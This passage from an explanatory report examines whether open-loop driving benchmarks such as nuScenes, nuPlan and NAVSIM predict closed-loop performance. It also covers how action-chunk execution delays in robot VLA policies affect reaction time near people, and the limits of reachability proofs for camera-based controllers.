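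Part of the explanation is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead, where holding the current speed and direction is usually enough. The recorded speed and acceleration also reflect the human driver's decisions. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the braking already shows in the ego status, and a model can get the next three seconds roughly right by continuing it. When the model is driving, it has to start braking without that clue. Li and colleagues left the car's recent path out of Ego-MLP for a similar reason, since a human driver had produced it.

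Cameras did help with avoiding kerbs. UniAD with ego status hit them about half as often as the camera-free Ego-MLP, a difference that didn't appear in the standard metrics. Since the kerb test is also open-loop, some of the standard tests' weakness came from easy scenes and lax scoring, which better recordings and metrics could fix.

Researchers still use the older measures, path error and collision rate. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) use them to score UniAD and VAD on new recordings of motorway work zones, where shifted lanes and temporary barriers make the scenes harder than most of nuScenes. The collision rate now counts cones and barriers as well as vehicles. They report fewer collisions for VAD, and the gap widens as the planned path gets longer. Those paths all start from a position that a human driver chose, so the result does not show which planner would get through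 the work zone by itself.

### Better forecasts, worse driving

The nuPlan benchmark, which draws on 1,300 hours of real driving, lets researchers score the same planner in both open and closed loop. In open loop, the score compares the planner's path over the next eight seconds with the human driver's. In closed loop, the planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds and earns points for making progress, keeping a safe distance and driving comfortably, with heavy penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. The other vehicles either follow their recorded paths whatever the car does (non-reactive simulation) or respond using a simple car-following rule. Every planner receives perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors don't affect the scores.

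*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared six planners in this way. All scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
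| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |

The three planners with the best open-loop scores had the three worst closed-loop scores. PDM-Open, which came first in open loop, is a small network that receives only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, so it has no information about other road users. IDM is a car-following formula from 2000 that speeds up towards a target speed and slows down as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks. PDM-Closed tries 15 variations of IDM in a quick internal simulation and picks the best.

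In one scene in the paper, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, so its open-loop score was very poor, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but within half a second of taking control it was extrapolating its own small errors, and it eventually left the road.

The six planners differ in many ways, so the ranking alone can't show what caused the reversal. Two of the experiments each changed a single planner. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's acceleration limit to a tenth of normal, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its two closed-loop scores fell from 76 to 66 and from 77 to 54. They also added a learned correction to PDM-Closed that moved only the points more than two seconds ahead. The nuPlan controller uses only the first two seconds of a path, so the car drove exactly as before, but the planner's open-loop score doubled from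 42 to 84.

An early version of that hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The challenge averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores, so teams had a reason to do well at both, and the reversal there was milder. Of the five entries the paper lists, the winner ranked first in closed loop and fourth in open loop. The entry with the best open-loop score ranked third in closed loop.

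The benchmark may favor the rule-based planners. PDM-Closed chooses among its options with a formula much like the one nuPlan uses for scoring. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, reports the same split between learned and rule-based planners but warns that the simulated traffic follows a rule similar to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. When the traffic only replayed its recorded paths, IDM still beat the best learned planner, but only by 76 to 73. Closed-loop benchmarks also have other flaws. In this one, the human driver's recorded path scores only 80 among reactive traffic. These flaws don't make the open-loop score more reliable, since it doubled without any change in the driving.

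Tests of individual parts of the pipeline have the same problem. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues connected several models that predict other road users' movements to planners and tested the combinations. More accurate predictions didn't always lead to better driving. In some cases, a smaller version of a model, with up to 86% fewer parameters, did as well as the full version or better. Driving quality also depended on whether predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next, which a score averaged over separate predictions doesn't measure.

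### Counting collisions and progress

Several of the researchers behind the nuPlan comparison went on to help create NAVSIM, a benchmark that keeps the recordings but changes the scoring. The model receives real sensor data from one moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along that path while everyone else follows their recorded paths. The score is:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

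NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and DAC for "drivable area compliance", which means staying on the road. TTC (time to collision) reflects whether the car keeps a safe margin from others, C is comfort, and EP (ego progress) is how far the car gets along its route. Each runs from 0 to 1. A path that leaves the road has a DAC of 0, so it scores 0 however good the rest is. A path that is perfect except for an EP of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92. Choosing a different safe path from the human driver does not in itself lower the score.

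This is still open-loop evaluation, because the model makes one plan and never receives an observation from where that plan would take the car. A second version of the benchmark adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also partly tests recovery by making the model plan again from synthetic sensor data, which the developers generated in advance for positions near the likely end of its first plan (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The NAVSIM scores below come from the first version.

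In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch asked whether NAVSIM scores predict scores on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react to the car. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light) and averaged over the routes. The researchers used published results for 15 planners and ran no new tests. Eight of the planners had complete scores on both benchmarks.

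| Planner | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
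| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for the collision measure. Collision scores ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5 across the eight planners, which leaves little difference to rank them by. Comfort scores were close to perfect for all eight.

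SafeDrive is the main exception. It has the best collision score and ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues' own data don't support their explanation, which is that SafeDrive is too cautious and Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. SafeDrive ranks third for progress, ahead of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtake it in the Bench2Drive ranking. The version of the driving score in their comparison also leaves out penalties for low speed.

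SafeDrive beats VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on all four NAVSIM measures that vary between planners, so no sensible reweighting could put it below them. Either its closed-loop result was a fluke, or something that NAVSIM doesn't measure went wrong. Small errors may have built up over a longer route, or other road users may have reacted in ways that the recordings don't include. Bench2Drive also has to turn each path into steering and braking commands, which is another source of error. The study can't separate these possibilities.

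Eight planners are a very small sample for judging which score is best. A rough 95% interval around the 0.90 correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98, and leaving out SafeDrive raises the collision measure's correlation from 0.45 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler formula, NC × DAC × EP, which also reaches 0.90, but so does the sum of DAC and EP. The formulas may tie only because the sample is so small.

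The closed-loop scores are noisy too. The same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and the published figures typically come from one run. The gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt is 2.3 points, which is smaller than that variation.

The planners also differ in their network architectures, sensors and training data. Bench2Drive supplies its own simulated training data, so a planner's two scores will generally come from two networks with the same design but different training data. The correlation is therefore evidence about designs, and much weaker evidence about whether a particular trained network, which is what would go into a car, will drive as well as its open-loop score suggests.

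Wang and colleagues had path-error figures for seven planners. If path error were a useful measure, it would have a strongly negative correlation with driving performance, because lower error should go with better driving. They report a correlation of −0.36, but ranking the values in their own table gives about −0.14. Neither is statistically significant. With only seven planners, though, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.79 in either direction to be significant, so the data can't rule out a moderate relation.

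The 0.90 correlation and the one for path error are hard to compare directly because they come from different groups of planners and slightly different scoring rules. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both groups. NAVSIM ranks these three in the same order as the closed-loop score, while path error ranks them in reverse. Three planners is a tiny sample, but their rankings agree with the nuPlan results, and comparing the same planners is fairer than comparing the two correlations.

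### The case for open-loop tests

Recordings have a clear advantage over a simulator because the sensor data and the other road users' behaviour are real. Even Li and colleagues, who exposed the weakness of nuScenes scores, accept that closed-loop simulation differs greatly from the real world.

Waymo has published the best evidence that open-loop scores can track closed-loop driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one basic design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of human driving. The models' open-loop errors fell steadily as training compute increased.

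Baniodeh and colleagues then gave the models control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among a mix of replayed and reactive road users. The models replanned every tenth of a second. The number of failed scenarios also fell steadily with more training. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest earlier studies found otherwise because those studies compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once.

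That explanation fits most of the evidence, but it can't account for IDM and the PDM hybrid, where changing a single planner improved one score without improving the other. The difference is probably that more training made Waymo's models better at the whole task, whereas lowering IDM's acceleration limit or correcting the far end of the PDM hybrid's path made the output more like human driving without improving the driving.

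The Waymo result also has limits. The study counted a scenario as failed if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The last two kinds of failure measure resemblance to a human, so they should fall as a model gets better at imitation. The study doesn't give a separate trend for collisions. The researchers also used closed-loop tests to adjust each model until all of them were about equally assertive, so the open-loop scores didn't predict the results entirely on their own. They caution that their range of computing budgets is too small to establish a mathematical law for closed-loop failures.

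Baniodeh and colleagues tested only one architecture in the Waymo study, so their results can't show whether the relation holds across architectures. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that it doesn't.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports part of Waymo's finding with a different simulator. The researchers trained one model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning (trial and error), using increasingly large sets of scenes. In closed-loop tests on new scenes, the models collided and left the road less often as the training data grew, though the imitation model's gains levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. This shows that closed-loop driving can improve predictably with more data, but not that an open-loop score would have predicted the improvement.

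Harder scenes may also make open-loop scores more informative. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions in the CARLA simulator and filled them with traffic that roadside cameras had recorded. They trained five planners on 400 clips and scored them in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop tests used replayed traffic that didn't react to the car.

| Planner | Path error | Closed-loop success rate | Closed-loop driving score |
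|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% | 77.6 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% | 48.5 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% | 29.0 |

AD-MLP, like Ego-MLP, works without cameras. It had matched the leading planners on nuScenes in an earlier study, but here it came last on both measures. Path error separated the two weak planners from the three strong ones, but it didn't rank the strong ones correctly. UniAD drove much better than the other two, yet had the highest path error of the three. On the work-zone recordings, Xie and colleagues had found fewer open-loop collisions for VAD than for UniAD, but UniAD finished ahead of VAD here in closed loop.

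Yu and colleagues argue that open-loop tests remain useful if the scenes are complex enough. The comparison with AD-MLP is weaker support for this than it looks. AD-MLP's error was 5 metres after one second. In that time, braking or accelerating at 3 m/s² moves a car only 1.5 metres from where it would have been at constant speed, so a model given the car's speed should rarely be 5 metres out, even at a busy junction. AD-MLP may have learned badly from 400 clips. In that case, the test shows that path error can identify a broken planner, which is useful but much easier than choosing between good ones.

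### What a good ranking says about safety

If a future open-loop score perfectly predicted the Bench2Drive ranking of hundreds of planners, it would be an excellent tool for choosing which planner to develop further. It still wouldn't show that any of them was safe, because a correlation between rankings stays the same if every planner becomes ten times more dangerous. SparseDriveV2 drove best of the eight planners in the Bosch study, but it completed only 70% of its routes without an offence.

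The scales are too coarse for safety work. SafeDrive's collision score of 99.5 on NAVSIM, the highest of the eight, corresponds to about one at-fault collision in every 200 four-second clips, or one for every 13 minutes of driving. This isn't a crash rate, because benchmark clips aren't a fair sample of ordinary driving. But a planner could cut its real crash rate from one in a million clips to one in ten million without changing the score.

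An overall driving score also mixes safety with other skills. Bench2Drive multiplies penalties by the percentage of the route completed, so a planner can raise its score by getting further as well as by crashing less. This may partly explain why progress predicted the driving score better than the collision measure did. The result doesn't show that progress matters more than avoiding collisions. A safety assessor would want to know how often each planner hits someone, how badly, and in which conditions, and could learn little of this from either benchmark's overall score.

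A score that tracks good driving across existing planners may stop doing so once teams optimise for it. The hybrid planner that won the nuPlan challenge shows how easily this can happen. Its designers were open about what they had done and wanted to expose the problem, but a team could accidentally produce the same effect by keeping whichever version of its model scores best.

For a developer, the Waymo result is more practical. If a company keeps the same basic design and trains a larger version, a lower open-loop error is decent evidence that the new version will also drive better on average. A safety case also needs evidence that the new version is good enough for its operational design domain, and that it hasn't become worse in some rare situation while improving overall. A test set of ordinary recordings may contain few examples of that situation, and if the car gets into it only through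 its own earlier mistakes, the recordings may contain none.

Tests on recorded data are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If a planner's path from a recorded scene runs into a parked van, developers have found a fault in a few seconds of computing, without a simulator or a test track. If the path goes round the van, they have checked only one plan, starting from a position that a human driver had reached safely.

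## What happens when a robot executes planned actions without looking again?

When a model is tested on recorded data, its actions don't affect its next input. Many robot arms also run without this feedback in ordinary use, for up to about a second at a time, while they carry out an action chunk predicted from a single observation.

Executing planned actions without looking again gives slow models time to compute, makes motion smoother, and under some conditions stops small errors from growing. But it delays the robot's response to anything new, such as a person walking up to it. Several recent methods raise task success despite this delay, but most do little to base actions on newer images, and a success rate doesn't show how quickly the robot would react to a person.

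### From one image to half a second of movement

A robot usually carries out only part of each chunk before the policy takes a new observation and predicts the next one. Three quantities describe the timing:

- The prediction horizon, H, is the number of actions in the chunk.
- The execution horizon, K, is the number the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk.
- The inference delay, d, is the number of control steps that pass between an observation and the moment its chunk is ready.

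*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives realistic values for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model predicts 50 actions of 20 ms each, so H is 50 and a chunk covers one second. In the usual setup, called synchronous execution, the robot carries out 25 actions and then stands still while the model computes the next chunk. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the arm is still moving. With the paper's method, the delay was about six steps, or 120 ms.

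The timeline below shows asynchronous execution with H = 50, K = 25 and d = 6.

| Time | What happens | Age of the image behind the current action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The model receives image A and starts computing chunk A. The arm is still following the previous chunk. | 500 ms |
| 100 ms | The arm starts its last action from the previous chunk. | 600 ms |
| 120 ms | Chunk A is ready. The arm skips six actions whose time has passed and starts with the seventh. | 120 ms |
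| 500 ms | The model receives image B and starts computing chunk B. | 500 ms |
| 600 ms | The arm starts its last action from chunk A, the 31st. | 600 ms |
| 620 ms | Chunk B takes over. | 120 ms |

The arm never uses the last 19 actions of chunk A. In general, the observation behind an action is between d and d + K steps old (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025, *Leave No Observation Behind*). The paper also shows that K must be between d and H − d. If K is smaller, the model can't produce chunks fast enough, and if it is larger, the arm runs out of actions before the next chunk arrives.

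The same numbers determine the robot's longest reaction time, which is K + d steps. If something changes just after the model receives image A, the change first appears in image B and can't affect the arm until 620 ms.

### A person walks towards the arm

Suppose a robot carries out all 50 actions in a chunk at 50 actions a second, which takes one second. Just after the model receives its image, a person two metres away starts walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, while the arm moves towards them at 0.5 m/s. The gap closes at 2.1 m/s, so the arm hits the person before the robot uses a new image.

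With a reaction time of 70 ms, the gap would close by only about 0.15 metres. The robot in the timeline falls in between, with a longest wait of 620 ms, in which the gap closes by 1.3 metres.

The speeds and the 70 ms are illustrative assumptions, and the example leaves out any separate safety system that might stop the arm. It also leaves out braking time, so the real distances would be longer. Synchronous execution has one small advantage here, because the arm doesn't move towards anyone while it waits for its next chunk.

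### Why designers accept the delay

At 50 actions a second, a policy that processed a new observation before every action would have 20 ms to compute each one. Black and colleagues note that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, takes 46 ms on a powerful graphics card just to process its inputs, before it generates any actions. Even a version of OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed took 321 ms. Predicting a chunk of actions at once spreads the time for one slow computation over all of them. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, adds that predicting actions together gives smoother movements than predicting them one at a time.

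A robot that replans often has trouble moving smoothly, because there may be several good ways to do a task. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The current chunk of actions takes the arm over the obstacle, and the next chunk, computed from a slightly later image, takes it under. Either plan would work, but switching halfway produces a violent jerk. Averaging the two reduces the jerk but may steer the arm into the obstacle.

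Chunks can also limit compounding error, the build-up of small mistakes. A common explanation, though no longer the most precise one, is that a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong.

### When open-loop chunks help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if the machine is stable in a particular sense, executing actions in chunks can prevent the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues had proved possible.

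Imagine two runs of the same machine that start in slightly different states and receive slightly different actions. The machine meets the stability condition if, for every such pair of runs,

gap after t steps ≤ C·ρᵗ·(starting gap) + C·Σⱼ ρᵗ⁻ʲ·(difference in actions at step j)

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t, C is a constant of at least 1, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The first term means that the effect of a different starting state fades. The second means that the effect of a different action fades too. If C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, a 10 cm starting gap shrinks to about 1 cm after ten identical actions. The full name for this property is exponential incremental input-to-state stability. It has to hold in open loop, without any help from the learned policy.

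The reason chunks help is easiest to see in a simplified version. Each time the policy looks, it may overreact to a small error and make it up to M times larger. While the arm then carries out K actions without looking, the machine's own stability shrinks the error by a factor of ρᴷ. The error shrinks overall if M·ρᴷ is less than 1, which means

K > log M / log(1/ρ)

With M = 5 and ρ = 0.8, K must be at least 8, and doubling M to 10 raises that minimum only to 11. Zhang and colleagues prove a condition of the same form, in which M depends on C and on how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. Their theorem also requires the policy to be stable in the imagined future it uses to compute a chunk, though that future needn't match the real machine. When these conditions hold, the total error over a task is at most a constant times the policy's error on the expert's data. The constant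 doesn't grow with the length of the task, so this bound is much better than the T²ε bound for policies in general.

The robot gets this benefit only if it executes the chunk, so a policy that predicts a long chunk but replans after every action loses the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a difficult simulated task, hanging up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate without any retraining. The policy received the full state of the scene, so the chunks weren't helping merely by making up for something hidden from the cameras.

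The stability condition is realistic for many robot arms. If the policy outputs target positions and a fast motor controller tracks them, the controller pulls the arm back towards its target after a disturbance. The condition is less realistic when a policy commands forces directly or has to keep something balanced. For machines that are unstable in open loop, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth in the worst case. For these machines, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's movements during some of the recordings, so that the data include recoveries.

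A person in the workspace violates the condition. Suppose two runs differ only in that the person stands a metre further left in one of them. The arm's motor controllers can bring the arm to the same place in both runs, but nothing does the same for the person, or for a cup that someone has moved. The theorem therefore explains why chunks help an arm follow a demonstrated movement in a scene that behaves as it did in training, but it gives no reason to expect a safe response to a surprise. It doesn't justify very long chunks either, since Zhang and colleagues find that chunks longer than the required minimum add little benefit.

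### Joining one chunk to the next

Real-time chunking (RTC), introduced by Black and colleagues, addresses the jerk between chunks. It works without retraining on policies that generate a chunk by refining random numbers over several passes. The policy starts generating the next chunk while the arm is still following the current one. RTC fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to those the arm will carry out before that chunk is ready. It pulls the actions after these towards the old plan with decreasing strength, and leaves the last K free.

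Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking (RTC) with π0.5 on a two-armed robot. They used six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables, folding clothes, making a bed and putting dishes in a sink, with ten trials for each method and delay. They ran the system at its normal speed and with 100 and 200 ms of added delay. RTC's throughput, which combines speed and success, didn't fall as the delay increased, while the stop-and-wait method's fell steadily. With the added delays, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

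*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that moves some of the work into training, where simulated delays teach the policy to continue from actions already under way. In simulation, this version beat the original at delays of two steps or more. On two real tasks, building boxes and making espresso, the two versions performed about equally well, but the new one had an average delay of 108 ms instead of 135 ms. The training covered delays of up to 200 ms, so a slow network connection could still cause longer delays than the policy was trained on.

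Neither version gives the arm newer images during a chunk. RTC's apparent immunity to delay also depends on the task. Sendai and colleagues tested RTC on Kinetix, a set of twelve fast-moving simulated tasks such as catching and balancing. The table gives average success rates when the robot switches chunks as often as the delay allows. "Simple switching" means starting each new chunk as soon as it is ready, without matching it to the old one. A2C2 is Sendai and colleagues' own method.

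| Inference delay | Simple switching | RTC | A2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78.1% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| 2 steps | 75.7% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| 3 steps | 59.3% | 74.8% | 87.4% |
| 4 steps | 51.2% | 62.9% | 86.5% |

RTC performs better than simple switching throughout, but its performance drops by 25 percentage points as the delay grows from one step to four. Folded shirts and network cables mostly stay where they are while a robot computes, and π0.5 could usually try again after a mistake, but a robot that misses a falling object can't retry.

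### Getting newer information into a chunk

A2C2 (Asynchronous Action Chunk Correction) adds a small network that runs at every control step. It receives the latest observation, the planned action and that action's place in the chunk, and outputs a correction to add to the planned action. The large policy is unchanged. Developers train the small network on the same demonstrations to predict the difference between the expert's action and the policy's planned action.

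Sendai and colleagues report that A2C2 outperforms RTC by 23 percentage points with long delays and by 7 with long execution horizons. Both figures match their Kinetix results. In the abstract, they attribute the 7 points to LIBERO Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves bowls, but their LIBERO results compare A2C2 only with simple switching. With a 10-step delay and 40 actions per chunk, A2C2 succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for simple switching.

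Of these methods, A2C2 comes closest to restoring a closed loop, because a new image can change the next action. The evidence so far is from simulation, and on Kinetix the network received exact positions and speeds instead of images. The network learned its corrections from successful demonstrations, so if nobody walked into the scene during them, it has had no examples of stopping for a person.

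*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tries to compensate for outdated observations by predicting where the arm will be and what the cameras will show when the next chunk begins. It bases these predictions on the last image and the actions the arm is about to carry out. The system shifts parts of the image representation to follow the arm's motion, fills in areas that the arm will uncover, and gives the result to the unchanged policy. Jiang, Zou and colleagues report smoother motion and faster completion than with RTC when using π0.5 on a real cup-hanging task.

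Most of what changes in a robot's view over a tenth of a second comes from the robot's own movement, so it is reasonable to forecast the current view from an older image. But the forecast can't show a person who wasn't in that image, so the policy may receive a convincing picture of an empty workspace after someone has entered.

Park and Tulsiani (2026), in *πR²*, measured about 60 ms for the GR00T N1.7 model to process its images and another 80 ms to generate a chunk of actions. Readings of the robot's own body, such as joint positions, take far less time to process. πR² uses fresh body readings for every update and reuses the latest available image features, which a background process replaces when it can. It also keeps the next few actions in the chunk almost finished, so each update needs one refining pass instead of four.

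On a real arm and robot hand, this allowed 25 updates a second. Park and Tulsiani report success rates up to 23% higher than the best alternative in simulation and up to 30% higher on the real robot. They describe the policy as acting on a fresh observation every 40 ms, but only the body readings are that recent, and the image features are older. In the example of the approaching person, the gap closes by only 8 cm in 40 ms, but joint sensors can't detect a person before contact. Fresh body readings could help the robot respond to an unexpected touch or a slipping object.

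In *DREAM-Chunk* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policy generates several candidate action chunks from one image, and a small network called a world model predicts the results of each. At every step, the system compares the latest observation with these predictions and takes the next action from the chunk whose prediction fits best.

Their clearest result comes from a Franka arm that had to insert a can into a container while someone moved the container by hand. π0.5 succeeded in 10% of 20 trials with ordinary execution of one-second chunks and in 65% with five candidate chunks, although computing the chunks took 635 ms instead of 195 ms and the arm paused visibly. Ten or more candidates, computed on a remote machine, took longer still, and success fell to between 30% and 40%. On three tasks with a cheaper arm, the gains were two to four extra successes in 20 trials, which could be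 due to chance.

The system can only switch to plans that the policy has already produced. If none of the candidate chunks involves backing away from a person, choosing the best match won't make the arm do so. Chen and colleagues had hoped to find the robot changing strategy when something went wrong, but most corrections were small variations on the same movement.

### Comparing strategies on one model

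These results come from different robots, tasks and baselines, so the gains can't be ranked against each other. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison by testing several execution strategies on the same model, π0.5. The tests took place in simulation and on a real arm that had to pick cubes from a conveyor belt, grasp a rolling can and put an object into a moving cup. Of the five methods above, the paper includes only RTC.

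On the conveyor, with ten actions per chunk, the asynchronous methods, which compute while the arm moves, succeeded in 60% to 75% of trials, compared with 20% for the two policies that stopped to compute. Smooth transitions between chunks also mattered. The best method, ABPolicy, represents the arm's path as a smooth curve and fits each new curve to the movement just completed. RTC did as well as FASTER, which is designed to deliver the first action sooner, even though in a separate timing test RTC's first action took about 0.33 seconds to arrive and FASTER's took about 0.10 seconds.

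Replanning more often gave mixed results. A version of π0.5 with 1,000 steps of extra training on the task did best with 5 actions per chunk, while a version with 5,000 steps did best with 15. The second version had learned to begin each chunk with almost no movement, so frequent replanning kept returning it to a slow start. It is therefore risky to shorten the execution horizon for safety without retesting the same trained model.

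Li, Han and colleagues also tested a method that replans early when the policy is uncertain, but it never beat the best fixed horizon. They point out that a policy can be confident in its plan just as an object is about to move away, which is when a new image would help most. The same problem would affect a robot that relied on its own uncertainty to decide when to check for people.

The main comparisons had only 15 to 20 trials for each real-robot setting, so small differences mean little. The tests were also slow compared with human movement. The fast conveyor ran at 5 cm a second, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 32 times as fast. On that conveyor, ABPolicy succeeded in 13% of trials at the normal rate of 20 actions a second and in 93% at 30 actions a second.

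### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate averages over trials, but protecting a person near the arm requires a limit on the longest possible reaction time. That time can increase without lowering the task score. In Black and colleagues' experiments, an extra 200 ms of delay didn't reduce RTC's throughput. For a robot that uses 25 actions from each chunk, the same change raises the longest wait from 620 to 820 ms. In the example of the approaching person, the gap closes by another 42 cm during the added delay.

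Most published timings are averages, which makes them a poor substitute for an upper limit. Li, Han and colleagues calculated theirs from successful trials only, which leaves out any trial that failed because the model responded too slowly. A busy processor or a poor network connection can make a single computation take much longer than average. RTC estimates the next delay from its longest recent delay, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee that the next one won't be longer.

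The score also leaves out contact force, so a robot that puts a cup on a shelf gets the same score whether or not it pressed hard against someone's hand on the way. Open-loop execution can increase that force. Suppose a motor controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and a hand blocks an arm that is following a path at 0.5 m/s. After 0.1 seconds, the planned position is 5 cm beyond the hand and the arm pushes with 50 newtons. After 0.4 seconds, it pushes with 200 newtons, unless a force limit prevents it. The tracking that makes the arm stable enough for Zhang and colleagues' theorem also makes it push harder.

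Scoring can reward the wrong behaviour by counting a robot as successful if it brushes past someone and finishes its task, but as failed if it stops for them and runs out of time. Li, Han and colleagues recommend reporting the age of observations alongside success, which would help. A safety case needs the maximum age, measured on the actual robot with failed trials included. An assessor would then need to add the arm's stopping time, and to know how fast the arm could move and how hard it could push before it stops.

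## Can the whole loop be proved safe?

Engineers can prove that a controller keeps a machine safe as long as its perception errors stay within stated limits, but they can't prove that a camera-based perception model will stay within those limits in the real world. Instead, they measure the model's errors and attach a probability to the result, which applies only in conditions like those where they took the measurements.

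Unlike recorded data and success rates, even a partial proof covers every state the machine could reach from a given start, including those it reaches through its own mistakes.

### Following every possible state at once

A simulation follows one run from one starting state, while reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states. It calculates every state the machine could be in after one step, uses that set to calculate the next set, and so on. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, no run from the starting set can become unsafe in the period covered.

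Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in a lane 3.6 metres wide, so it can be up to 90 cm off-centre before it crosses a line. Let s be its distance to the right of the lane's centre, and ŝ the estimate from perception. At each step, the policy moves the car back by half the estimated distance:

s′ = s − ½ŝ

The car starts within 40 cm of the centre, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 10 cm. Each step halves the car's true offset, and the perception error adds at most 5 cm. The car is therefore within 25 cm of the centre after one step, 17.5 cm after two and about 14 cm after three, and this bound keeps shrinking towards 10 cm. This short calculation shows that the car never leaves its lane in any of the infinitely many possible runs.

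Exact calculations are rarely possible for real systems, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. The larger set can't leave out a real danger, but it can cause false alarms. If the software ignores the link between s and ŝ, for example, it has to allow for a car 40 cm to the right with an estimate of 50 cm to the left, which puts the limit at 65 cm after one step. After two steps the limit is 102.5 cm, outside the lane, although the real car is heading for the centre.

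Good tools track such links. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses one that describes each set with a polynomial plus a small interval for the remaining error. One of the paper's test systems is a version of the toy car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The controller is a neural network with two layers of 16 neurons that takes only the car's position and velocity as inputs. Researchers had already proved that this network gets the car out from a range of starting positions, provided it receives the true values.

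### The missing model of the camera

The proof no longer applies once the car has to estimate its position from a camera. In Geng and colleagues' version, the perception network takes a picture of 400 by 600 pixels, or 240,000 numbers. Networks of that size are hard to analyse. A more basic problem is that the software has to be given the set of pictures to run through the network, and this set depends on g, the function that turns the state of the world into an image. For a car somewhere near the bottom of the valley, the set would have to include every picture a camera could take of it there, in any light and with any amount of blur.

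Nobody has an exact version of g for a real camera. Geng and colleagues note that simple physical models of lenses and laser beams are easy to analyse but miss effects such as reflected laser rays. A learned image generator can capture more, but the proof then applies to the generator's images, which may not match the camera's.

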